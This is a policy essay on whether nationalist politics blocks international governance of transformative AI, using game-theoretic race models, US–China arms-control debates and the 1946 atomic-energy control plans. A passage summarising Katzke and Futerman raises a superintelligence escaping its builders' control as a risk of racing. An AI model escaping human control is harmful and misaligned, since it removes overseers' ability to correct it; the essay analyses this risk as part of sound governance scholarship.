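# Nationalism and the feasibility of shared global governance of transformative AI

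## What nationalism is and what shared governance of AI would require

Shared governance of artificial intelligence (AI) is any arrangement in which states accept common rules, inspection or decisions over the technology. It can range from a telephone line for reporting accidents to a joint authority. Many people who want such arrangements fear that nationalist politics will prevent them, and Danny Bressler expressed an early version of that fear in *The Problem with Brexit* (2016). The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the essay a week after British voters chose to leave the European Union. Bressler argued that nationalism was drawing countries away from international institutions just as powerful new technologies made those institutions necessary.

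Bressler drew an analogy with the atomic bomb. A country could handle most twentieth-century problems, such as public health and schooling, by itself, but the first nuclear test, on 16 July 1945, created a problem that no country could handle alone. Humanity then went seventy years without a nuclear war, largely because of international institutions and agreements. Bressler expected AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology to give similarly dangerous power to whoever develops and controls them, and thought that a Cold War-style race for these technologies would sooner or later turn a close call into a catastrophe.

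It is unclear how much the nuclear example shows. Bressler admits that nobody can say how the Cold War would have gone without the United Nations, and asserts only that the odds of disaster would have been higher. The example also doesn't fully support the essay's call for stronger global institutions. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their arsenals while they remained enemies, which is evidence that rivals can strike narrow bargains, but weak evidence that states would accept a single authority over a dangerous technology. Nationalism could easily block such an authority and still allow narrow bargains.

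### Nationalists in and near power in late 2026

Bressler named Donald Trump in the United States, Nigel Farage in the United Kingdom, Marine Le Pen in France and Heinz-Christian Strache in Austria. None of the four led a government at the time. Trump is now president, and *How Populist Middle Powers Are—and Are Not—Reshaping Global Politics* (Chivvis, Mukherjee and Vaishnav, 2026) describes him as the standard-bearer of a right-wing populist vision of world order that puts national sovereignty above international institutions. The paper places Narendra Modi of India, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye and Javier Milei of Argentina, all in office, in the same broad movement.

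Le Pen is running for the French presidency, and the first round is on 18 April 2027. A survey of 3–5 November 2026 gave her between 34% and 36% of the first-round vote, according to Reuters' *Le Pen and Melenchon ahead in 2027 French presidential race, poll shows* (2026). In Austria, the Freedom Party, which Strache led in 2016 and Herbert Kickl leads now, won the 2024 election with nearly 29% but stayed in opposition. Greilinger's *The Far Right Is Winning In Austria* (2025) recounts how its coalition talks with the conservatives collapsed and three other parties then formed a coalition to keep it out of government. By mid-November 2026, one poll had the Freedom Party at 40%, as much as those three parties combined, according to UnserTirol24's *FPÖ in neuer Umfrage bei 40 Prozent* (2026).

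Bressler's list did not include Germany. The Alternative for Germany (AfD) won 43.8% of the vote in Saxony-Anhalt on 6 September 2026. On 8 December, the state parliament elected the party's candidate, Ulrich Siegmund, as premier with 44 of 83 votes. Xinhua's *AfD wins first German state premiership in Saxony-Anhalt* (2026) notes that no far-right politician had led a German state since the Second World War, and that at least five members of other parties must have voted for Siegmund. A state premier does not conduct foreign policy, so the direct effect on any AI agreement is small.

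Nationalist parties have also had setbacks. Viktor Orbán, the Hungarian prime minister who had done more than anyone to link these parties across borders, lost power in April 2026. By late October, Farage's party, Reform UK, had fallen to a new low in the pollster YouGov's tracker (Herbert, 2026, *Reform UK hit new low in YouGov polling as Labour lead grows*). A month later it had 22%, level with the Conservatives and three points behind Labour (YouGov, 2026, *Voting intention, 29-30 November 2026*).

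### Nationalism, populism, patriotism and rivalry

Nationalism is the view that the nation is the main object of political loyalty and that its government should put its interests and independence first. An earlier entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides nationalism into the attitude that members of a nation have when they care about their national identity and the actions they take to win or keep some form of political sovereignty. The pursuit of sovereignty is the part that conflicts with international rules.

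How strongly nationalism conflicts with shared governance depends on the kind of nationalism. In *Nation and nationalism*, the political philosopher David Miller (2017) contrasts an authoritarian form, which may justify aggression against neighbouring peoples, with a liberal form, which upholds people's right to form a political community with those they identify with and to protect their common culture. A liberal nationalist has no obvious principled reason to refuse a treaty that the nation's own government negotiated and can leave, but has a strong reason to refuse a world authority that can overrule that government.

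Populism sets a virtuous people against a corrupt elite. De Cleen, Glynos and Mondon (2021), in *Populist politics and the politics of “populism”*, describe this opposition as vertical, with ordinary people below and the powerful above, and nationalism as horizontal, separating members of the nation from outsiders. Brubaker (2020), in *Populism and nationalism*, objects that such a clean division misses what makes populist appeals work, since "the people" can mean the common folk, the sovereign citizenry and a bounded community all at once. If an international body sent inspectors to a country's data centres, a complaint that they are unelected experts would be populist, a complaint that they are foreigners would be nationalist, and a complaint that "the people never agreed to this" would be both.

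The distinction still matters because populism can damage diplomacy in ways that have little to do with the national interest. Career diplomats are easy targets for anti-elite politics. In their survey of national cases, Chivvis and colleagues report that Orbán and the Hungarian foreign minister replaced roughly 70% of the foreign ministry's professional staff with loyalists, and that Milei suspended the entrance examinations for Argentina's diplomatic service. A government that has done this may want an AI agreement but lack the people to negotiate a technical one.

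Patriotism is love of one's country, and it implies no particular view of treaties. In *Nationalism*, now the entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Miller (2025) observes that nationalism has proved resilient, though its critics have often hoped it would fade into something like patriotism. Miller recalls Francis Fukuyama's 1992 suggestion that national identity would withdraw from politics into private life, where the French would still savour their wines and the Germans their sausages.

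Ordinary rivalry is the hardest of these to separate from nationalism, since states compete for security and wealth whatever their leaders believe about the nation. Chatham House, a London think tank, reports that France and Germany successfully lobbied to weaken the European Union AI Act's rules for large general-purpose models because they worried about competitiveness. Neither country had a nationalist government at the time. A state's resistance to AI rules therefore doesn't prove that it is nationalist.

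India offers a rough way to separate the two, because it has a nuclear-armed rival on each side. Modi has repeatedly escalated against Pakistan. India carried out air strikes inside the country in 2019, and its operation in May 2025 set off the most dangerous conflict between the two countries in nearly three decades. Modi has been restrained towards China, despite repeated Chinese incursions along the disputed border. Chivvis and colleagues attribute the contrast to Hindu nationalism, which complicates relations with Pakistan in a way it does not with China. But China is also a much stronger opponent, which alone could explain the restraint. If the nationalist explanation is even partly right, the prospects for an agreement depend more on the role a particular rival plays in a country's politics than on how nationalist its government is in general.

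### Why AI might need joint rules

The argument for joint rules mainly concerns transformative AI, meaning AI whose effects on society would rival those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The argument has two parts.

One reason to govern AI jointly is that its harms can cross borders. A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights file and enough computing power can run the model in another country. A system that helps someone attack a power grid or design a pathogen can do damage far from its developer. A state that regulates its own companies strictly therefore remains exposed to careless developers and malicious users abroad, much as a country that cuts its own carbon emissions still warms because of other countries' emissions.

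The other part is the pressure to trade safety for speed. According to Chatham House, the United States and China are competing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which does most intellectual work at least as well as capable humans, or superintelligence, which is far more capable than humans in nearly every field. Either might give the winner a strategic advantage that no rival could match. Testing takes time, and each side may fear that the other will get ahead while it tests. Both might prefer that both be careful, but neither wants to be careful alone. An agreement could remove this dilemma, provided that each side can tell whether the other is keeping it.

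One serious reply is that a country hosting the leading companies can regulate them at home, which Chatham House gives as a reason why the United States has little incentive to bind itself by treaty. Governments also disagree about how large the danger is, and Chatham House itself judges that the consequences of failing to govern AI are still poorly understood. Nationalists object on principle that voters can dismiss a national government that regulates badly but have no such power over an international body. A mistake in worldwide rules would also apply everywhere, leaving no country free to do better. These replies are strongest against a global authority and much weaker against a channel through which two governments warn each other of an accident.

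### Five rungs of shared governance

Arrangements for sharing control of AI differ greatly in how much secrecy, freedom of action or advantage over others a state must give up. They fall into five levels, and a state gives up more at each level.

| Rung | Secrecy | Freedom of action | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Talks and incident channels | What a state chooses to report, including its own accidents | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
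| 2. Common standards | Test methods and some test results | Home rules must match an agreed text | Cost and delay for its companies |
| 3. Verified limits | The location and use of computing power, perhaps details of models | No development beyond the limit | The leader's chance to extend its lead, and the follower's to overtake |
| 4. A jointly run project or agency | Methods and results, at least towards partners | Major decisions need the partners' consent | Partners share benefits that one state might have kept |
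| 5. A single global community | Nearly everything about the most powerful AI | No opting out of common decisions | No state holds the most powerful AI for itself |

The United Nations has already established a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and a government can attend these talks without changing anything it does. A channel for reporting AI incidents requires slightly more of governments, since a report that a system has misbehaved also reveals something to rivals about what that system can do.

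Common standards need not be binding. Most major AI companies have agreed to the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which sets expectations on transparency, safety and security. Chatham House calls the code highly contested and vulnerable to political pressure. When every state must consent to a standard's text, negotiators can always reach agreement by asking for less. A state's signature on a weak standard is therefore little evidence that it would sign a strong one.

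Verified limits would require much larger concessions from governments than weaker forms of cooperation. Such limits might cap the computing power used to train a model or forbid certain kinds of system, and each party's compliance would be checked. According to Chatham House, the two leading powers resist them for different reasons. The United States does not want to constrain an industry in which it leads, and China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes. A government with no nationalist leanings might object for the same reasons.

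The Chinese objection also depends on the method. Instruments that counted chips or measured electricity use would reveal less than an inspector who examined the models, so better technology might let countries keep more of their secrets, though they would still give up just as much advantage. Outside China's state-directed laboratories, companies hold most of the information that an inspector would want, and governments often lack the staff, computing power and legal authority to obtain it even at home.

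A jointly run project or agency would go beyond checking. States might pool researchers and chips in one laboratory, or let a common body decide which systems anyone may train. National programmes to build "sovereign AI" work against such sharing, since they aim to keep models or computing power under a state's own control.

The most ambitious form of shared governance is a single global community, in which nearly all states act under one agreed set of rules and institutions for the most powerful AI. This conflicts with nationalism almost by definition. An AfD spokesperson once proposed replacing the European Union's "smoothie", in which national identities dissolve, with a "fruit salad" of sovereign nation-states. Someone who holds that view could accept a global authority only by ranking another goal, perhaps national survival, above independence. Under less ambitious arrangements, a nationalist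 government can simply weigh what it gains against what it gives up.

The ladder ranks arrangements by how deep they go, regardless of how many members they have. Two states could adopt verified limits or found a joint laboratory alone; only the global community needs nearly every state to join. States also don't have to climb the ladder in order. Chatham House expects that durable governance may come only in response to a crisis, once doing nothing is clearly worse politically than coordinating. Frightened governments might then skip the rungs for talks and standards.

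### What "feasible" means

An arrangement is feasible if states would sign it, ratify it and keep to it, and each step involves different people. Leaders sign agreements, but ratification usually involves a legislature. In the United States, a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so a minority can block one that the president supports. Keeping to an agreement then depends on later governments, including any that campaigned against it.

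Nationalist politics gives most cause for doubt about the last step. The United States has withdrawn from climate accords and from the World Health Organization. As president of the Philippines, Rodrigo Duterte shelved a 2016 arbitration ruling on the South China Sea that the country had won against China, and announced a "separation" from its American ally. His successor quickly reversed course. Chivvis and colleagues attribute the reversal to the lack of any party or bureaucracy behind the policy, and they expect changes to last longer where a party such as Modi's has adopted them. Similarly, a strong leader might be able to sign an AI agreement quickly, but if only that leader supported it, it might not survive the next election or even a quarrel with another leader. Relations between Modi and Trump soured within months, partly because Trump publicly took credit for the ceasefire between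 India and Pakistan in May 2025.

Other cases in the same study are more encouraging. Modi launched the International Solar Alliance and contributed constructively to the Paris climate negotiations of 2015. Erdoğan attacks Western dominance of international institutions but largely accepts their basic legal principles, and Orbán's government fought the European Union while remaining a member. The study finds that most of these leaders try to reshape institutions rather than leave them. That counts against the simplest reading of Bressler's argument, in which nationalism leads countries to withdraw from international institutions. But membership of a solar alliance requires very little of a government, and none of these leaders had to admit foreign inspectors to the laboratories on which they believed their country's future power depended.

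## How hostility between states changes the incentives to race

Whether a government would accept limits on its most powerful AI depends partly on how much it would mind a rival's success. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to quantify that attitude and work out its effects. It models several teams, which could be companies or countries, racing to build the first very powerful AI.

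### A race in which caution costs time

Each team has some capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so every precaution slows it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so the risk depends only on the winner's level of safety.

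In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out values of e above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

Each team's capability is drawn at random, with every value between 0 and µ equally likely. If µ is high, the outcome of the race depends mainly on capability, so a team gains little by skimping on safety. A team that skimps can easily overtake more capable ones if µ is low.

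The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. When no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, all n teams choose the same safety level, s. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, where e is enmity, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε, an expected loss of ε/n. Teams stop lowering safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en). Enmity and the number of teams appear in this formula only as a product, so doubling either one reduces safety by the same amount.

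Armstrong and colleagues also solve two other cases. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risk. When every team knows every team's capability, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by e, the hostility between teams. A leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 if e = 1, but 0.6 if e = 0.5, because a less hostile runner-up has less to gain from overtaking.

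| What each team knows | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 − µ/(en) if µ < en; otherwise 0 |
| Only its own | 1 − nµ/((n+1)(en−e+1)) if µ < en−e+1; otherwise (en−e+1)ⁿ/((n+1)µⁿ) |
| Everyone's | 1 − µ/(e(n+1)) if µ < e; otherwise 1 − µ/(e(n+1)) + (µ−e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n+1)µⁿ) |

With µ = 1, the formulas give these risks:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 1 |
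|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Only its own | 56% | 67% | 72% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk whatever the teams know, but it does not always remove it. When two teams each know only their own capability, the risk at µ = 1 is still one in three as enmity approaches zero, because a team that slowed down would let a weaker and less careful rival win. Some of the danger therefore comes from doubt about a rival's competence, which has nothing to do with nationalism.

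Extra teams usually raise the risk too, but they can lower it when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With µ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five, because the winner of a larger field is less likely to be a weak team that skimped on safety.

Surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. With two fully hostile teams and µ = 4, the risk is 8% if each team knows only its own capability and 23% if all capabilities are public, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts corners on safety. Shared governance needs openness, but an inspector might report only whether a rival is keeping an agreement, whereas the information in the model is about who is ahead. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that agreements need.

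### When a stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma

A smaller game, with illustrative numbers, makes the effect of enmity easier to see. Two equally strong states each choose Safe or Race. A state that races alone always wins, and otherwise each wins half the time. If one or both race, disaster occurs with probability p. As before, a state values its own victory at 1, its rival's at 1 − e and a disaster at 0. The table gives the payoffs for p = 0.2.

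| What happens to a state | Payoff | e = 0.2 | e = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are safe | 1 − e/2 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| It races alone | 1 − p | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Both race | (1 − p)(1 − e/2) | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| It is safe and its rival races | (1 − p)(1 − e) | 0.64 | 0.32 |

At e = 0.2, a state does best by being safe if it expects its rival to be safe (0.90 against 0.80), and by racing if it expects its rival to race (0.72 against 0.64). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only together, though each can catch a rabbit alone. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, think that competition between the United States and China has this form. They reason that one country's use of an AI model takes nothing away from another's. That is true, but any military advantage the model might bring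 one country would come at the other's expense.

When enmity (e) is 0.6, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Both states therefore race and get 0.56, although each would get 0.70 if both chose safety. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the game that Abraham, Kavner and Moon, researchers at the American institute RAND, used in 2025 to model the contest for AGI. Mutual safety is stable only if enmity is no more than twice the probability of disaster (p), so the game changes at e = 2p.

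If nationalism raises e, it makes cooperation harder well before e is high enough for a state to race regardless of what its rival does. A state in the stag hunt will choose safety only if it is confident enough that its rival will too. With p = 0.2, the confidence it needs is 21% at e = 0.1, 44% at e = 0.2, 71% at e = 0.3 and 100% at e = 0.4. One hostile government is also enough to make both states race. If one state has e = 0.6 and the other has e = 0.2, the first races regardless, and the second races because the first does.

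In this game, fear of the technology works in the opposite direction from hostility and can outweigh it. Two states with e = 0.6 can sustain mutual safety if they believe that racing brings disaster at least 30% of the time, while two much friendlier states, with e = 0.2, cannot sustain it if they put the danger at 5%.

Both states prefer mutual safety to mutual racing at every level of enmity (e) up to 1, but each is tempted to cheat on an agreement. If a state caught cheating finds its rival racing too, cheating no longer benefits a state once the chance of timely detection reaches 42% at e = 0.6, or 75% at e = 1. So even very hostile states could keep an agreement if they could monitor each other well enough, which is what designs for verification try to achieve.

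The game has a single finish line, whereas Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026) describes AI development as continuous, with no threshold that makes a country all-powerful. It notes that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. If rivals can soon copy a breakthrough, a state loses less by coming second and has less reason to gamble. Two other simplifications matter for nationalism. The game treats the two states as equally strong, and it treats each as a single person with one fixed attitude.

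### The argument that self-interest favours restraint

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that it is in states' own interest not to race to build superintelligence. The title alludes to proposals for an American crash programme like the one that built the atomic bomb, such as the AGI programme that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended Congress fund in 2024. Katzke and Futerman grant, as these proposals assume, that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and chiefly concerned with survival. They argue that, even on these assumptions, racing endangers the state that does it.

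The first danger Katzke and Futerman discuss is war. A nuclear power that expected a rival's superintelligence project to undermine its deterrent would have reason to attack the rival's data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. They consider three ways an attack might be avoided. The threatened state might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it isn't racing and there is no need to beat it. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely given the size of the data centres involved. Or the threatened state might expect to win the race itself, in which case the race is so close that neither side has time to spare for safety.

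A state that avoids war still has to control the system it builds. A system able to overwhelm a great power's armed forces would also threaten the country that built it if it escaped control. It would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew very quickly, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. Even a controlled system would give a few people, perhaps in a company or a security agency, the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens. Katzke and Futerman conclude that if the United States raced to protect liberal democracy from China, winning the race might destroy that democracy.

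Katzke and Futerman model the contest as a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. Each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then cooperate if it is just 11% confident that its rival will, so they think verification could be far from perfect and still be enough. But the 11% figure depends on the assumption that mutual cooperation is worth ten times as much as a race, which people who want to race would dispute.

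One of their examples shows how much the decision to build superintelligence depends on the payoffs. In it, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. They treat Chinese military dominance as equal to loss of control, which amounts to setting e at 1, so a government concerned with survival would build.

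Katzke and Futerman can still reach an optimistic conclusion because cooperation in the trust dilemma means that neither state builds superintelligence, so neither suffers the defeat it dreads. In the Safe or Race game, careful states keep competing, and a hostile state faces a 50% chance of that defeat. Suppose that both states value a world without superintelligence at 0.90, with p = 0.2 as before. Racing alone still yields 0.80, so neither gains by breaking a pause that its rival is keeping, however hostile they are. Hostility does raise how confident each state must be that its rival will keep the pause, to 71% at e = 0.6 and 80% at e = 1. Rivals too hostile to keep a shared safety standard might therefore keep a ban. This only works if governments value the present almost as much as victory, and a government that expects AI to bring rapid growth or lasting security may not.

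Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reach a similar conclusion without a formal model. They argue that the United States could lose the race, start a war or lose control of what it builds. They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a race would lead to an attack, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power going to war with another over activity that looks harmless. They think an attack would become more likely if a rival's systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves.

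A passage by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials who thought that way might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. In the Safe or Race game, a state at e = 1 would break a mutual safety agreement at any risk of disaster below 50%.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing. They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they suggest that American talk of a race could provoke one. The stag hunt supports this worry. At e = 0.2, whether the states race depends only on what each expects the other to do, so a false belief that China is racing would be enough to start a race.

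Their fallback is to share safety research, which they think could succeed even if limits on AI fail, because no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing research is attractive because it requires so little of a nationalist government. But if it cut p from 0.2 to 0.05, then at e = 0.2 the stag hunt would become a prisoner's dilemma, and two states that had been careful might start to race. If they were already racing, the research would make them safer.

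Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, conclude that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each state. In a stag hunt, this is true only if a state expects its rival to show restraint, and in a prisoner's dilemma, only if cheating carries a penalty. Their companion article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, addresses this problem by arguing that outsiders can verify and independently audit constraints on AI development. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, explicitly states that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. He thinks shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could provide this confidence without trust.

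### The realist reply: cheating and relative power

Dodge and Hochberg reject this reasoning in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research organisation. They argue that Beijing favours limits on AI because it intends to cheat. They expect that American companies would mostly obey a treaty because courts would enforce it, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. They compare such cheating to Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and to Soviet conduct under nuclear agreements.

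If they are right about China's intentions, the United States should race in either version of the game, since being the only careful state is the worst outcome short of disaster. Their argument is strong against an agreement that relies on good faith but much weaker against one with reliable detection, because a government has less reason to cheat if it expects its rival to catch it and then race. The imbalance they describe would still matter. Journalists, courts and whistleblowers can expose American cheating more easily than Chinese cheating, so equal inspection rules might not make both sides equally confident that the other is complying.

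Dodge and Hochberg also say that China wants limits because it is behind, especially in developing the large general-purpose models that other AI products depend on. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any agreement on the pace of development that would leave it permanently in second place. Both could be right, because they have different limits in mind. A cap that held the United States back until China caught up would suit China, while the United States would benefit from a freeze because it would keep its lead.

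In the Safe or Race game, the state that is behind may be the one that breaks a safety agreement, even if it is no more nationalist than the leader. Suppose that e = 0.3 and p = 0.2. Evenly matched states would keep the agreement at that level of enmity. But if the leader would win 80% of careful races, it gets 0.94 from mutual safety and has no reason to race, while the follower gets 0.76 and could get 0.80 by racing alone. This assumes that a follower that races alone overtakes the leader, which is unrealistic if the gap is large.

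Several writers therefore think that agreement becomes easier as rivals become more equal. The essay *Before parity* compares China's position to the Soviet Union's and concludes that credible talks on control must wait until Beijing has comparable capabilities. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, also holds that a truce makes more sense the closer the contest is, but it draws a different lesson, that cooperation could help both countries obtain transformative AI at about the same time and so preserve the balance of power. Asia Society estimates that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has narrowed from 12–14 months to two or three.

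The formal models also give some support to those who favor a race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States use some of it to work on safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with full information, a larger lead makes the winner safer. But teams in that model cannot attack or steal from one another, and when enmity is highest, the leader always uses its whole advantage for precautions. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would use a lead this way, since it has announced that it wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would have the goals its makers intended.

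### What nationalism adds to rivalry

States would compete over AI even if no nationalist held office. Katzke and Futerman assume that states care only about survival, and even these states regard a rival's military dominance as a disaster. Nationalism can't add much to hostility that is already this high. If superintelligence would put the loser of the race at the winner's mercy, replacing nationalist leaders with internationalist ones might change very little.

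Nationalism matters more if a country would lose prestige, markets or influence after a rival's victory but remain independent. If a foreign laboratory developed AI that produced excellent medicines, a government that cares mainly about its citizens' health might hardly mind and have an e of 0.2, while one that cares mainly about the nation's standing might have an e of 0.6. In the example, that difference turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. None of these models estimates e from the behaviour of real governments, so they can't show how large the effect is. They also can't show that a nationalist government is hostile to a particular rival. Modi, for example, has behaved differently towards Pakistan and China.

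Some hostility comes from fear, which a rival can reduce by changing its own behaviour. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, warn that if other states see American AI as a severe threat, they may take extreme preventive action. They suggest that the United States could protect itself by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten others. Such reassurance should work on a government that fears attack, but would do little to sway one that wants its nation to come first as an end in itself.

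Nationalism could also increase the number of competitors. Allies that might have shared one laboratory may each want sovereign AI, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. The effect is probably small as long as most national programmes are too far behind to win.

### A deal has to pass at home as well

A leader who wants an agreement may still be unable to deliver one. *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), by the political scientist Robert Putnam, describes diplomacy as a two-level game, in which leaders bargain with foreign governments while also needing support from groups at home that could block a deal, such as legislators, party allies, ministries and voters. Putnam called the range of deals that these groups would accept a government's "win-set". Two governments can agree only if their win-sets overlap.

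In a hypothetical negotiation, the United States and China discuss how many times a year foreign inspectors may visit each country's largest data centres. American senators would not support a treaty with fewer than six visits, and Chinese security officials would accept at most eight, so any number from six to eight would work. If a nationalist campaign against spies in the laboratories lowered the Chinese maximum to three, no deal would be possible, even though both leaders still wanted one and the technical dangers had not changed. In terms of the race models, nationalism can prevent an agreement without changing either leader's level of enmity (e).

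A narrow win-set, meaning a small range of agreements that could win approval at home, can help a negotiator. A president who can credibly say that the Senate will reject anything below eight visits may get the other side to accept eight when it would have preferred six. Nationalist opposition at home may therefore bring better terms, provided that some agreement remains acceptable to both sides. If both sides try this, they may fail to reach an agreement that both wanted.

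Leaders who make concessions to a rival state face criticism from others besides nationalists. In December 2025, Trump allowed the chipmaker Nvidia to sell its H200 processors to China in return for a 25% fee. Babic and Wong report that critics including Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, accused him of "selling out" national security. A president who is criticized this way for allowing chip sales can expect harsher criticism for a treaty that limits American AI. Leaders known for taking a hard line towards rivals (hawks) may be less vulnerable to such criticism than doves, and researchers have tested this possibility in survey experiments.

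Negotiations can also strengthen supporters of a policy at home. Putnam's main example was the Bonn summit of 1978, where West Germany promised to stimulate its economy and the United States promised to let domestic oil prices rise. Some people in each government already wanted their country's policy but could not get it through alone, and the foreign demand helped them succeed. Officials who want stricter AI safety rules could likewise use a rival's matching commitment to answer the objection that only their own country would slow down.

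Putnam distinguished between a government that breaks its word by choice and one that breaks it because it cannot secure support at home. A rival has to allow for both. If e and p are both 0.2, Beijing needs to be 44% confident of American restraint to hold back itself. Suppose it trusts the current president completely but sees a 60% chance that a successor will abandon the agreement while the race is still open. Its confidence is then 40%, and it races.

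## Earlier attempts to share control: atomic energy and pandemics

The race models show how hostility could prevent an agreement, but not how often it has. Two historical cases serve as partial tests. In 1946, the United States proposed an international authority to run the dangerous parts of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused. From 2020, almost every government faced the same virus, and many competed for vaccines.

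Two cases can't settle whether nationalism would prevent shared control of transformative AI. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that the atomic negotiations are a single observation, and that one large shock could have changed the result. They recommend studying how the people involved formed beliefs and made choices instead of relying mainly on the outcome. A case can disprove a sweeping claim, such as that enemies never limit their weapons, or reveal obstacles that are easy to miss in theory, but it can't show how the same negotiation would have gone under less nationalist governments.

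### A plan for international ownership

In January 1946, the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to find ways to keep atomic energy peaceful. To prepare the American position, a committee under Dean Acheson, then Under Secretary of State, appointed five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency. They included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected the obvious solution of banning atomic weapons and sending inspectors to check.

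Barnard and colleagues objected to relying on inspection alone because making fuel for power stations and making material for bombs are largely the same activity, so inspectors would have to work out what a plant's owners intended. They cited an estimate that a single plant for enriching uranium by diffusion would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. They thought the human problems were even worse. Few good scientists would want to spend their careers looking for evidence of bad faith. Foreigners asking questions in mines and factories would cause friction, and Americans would probably resent them as much as anyone. An agency that only did police work would also fall behind the science, and its inspectors might not recognise a new kind of bomb factory.

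Barnard and colleagues wanted an Atomic Development Authority to have the sole right to do "dangerous" work, such as mining uranium, enriching it, producing plutonium and studying atomic explosives. Countries and companies could still do "safe" work, such as using radioactive tracers in medicine. The plan depended on uranium being necessary for a bomb. Since only the Authority would be allowed to mine it, any national uranium mine would break the treaty, and an inspector who found one would not need to establish what the ore was for.

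The consultants also planned for failure. The Authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that no country would be far ahead if the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their territory. The United States would hand over its knowledge and facilities in stages. Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed just to discuss the plan might save a capable country up to one year of a five-year bomb programme. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* admits that any international control would hasten the end of the American monopoly, which the consultants expected to disappear anyway. They left the US government to decide when to stop making bombs.

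Part of the plan rested on the consultants' mistaken hope that "denaturing" reactor fuel, by mixing it with another form of the same element, would make it very hard to use in a bomb. They acknowledged that a country could reverse the process with enough effort. Zaidi and Dafoe report that other scientists criticised the idea soon after publication and that it never worked as hoped.

### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

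President Harry Truman appointed Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present an American plan to the Commission. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and made his own changes. In his speech of 14 June 1946, *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for any country that broke the agreement. He insisted that the five permanent members of the Security Council give up their right to veto such punishment. He also said the United States would stop making bombs only after the control system was working and the punishments were in place.

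Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with disarmament before control. Only the United States had atomic bombs at the time. According to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report from June 1946, his treaty would have given countries three months to destroy their bombs and six months to pass laws against violations.

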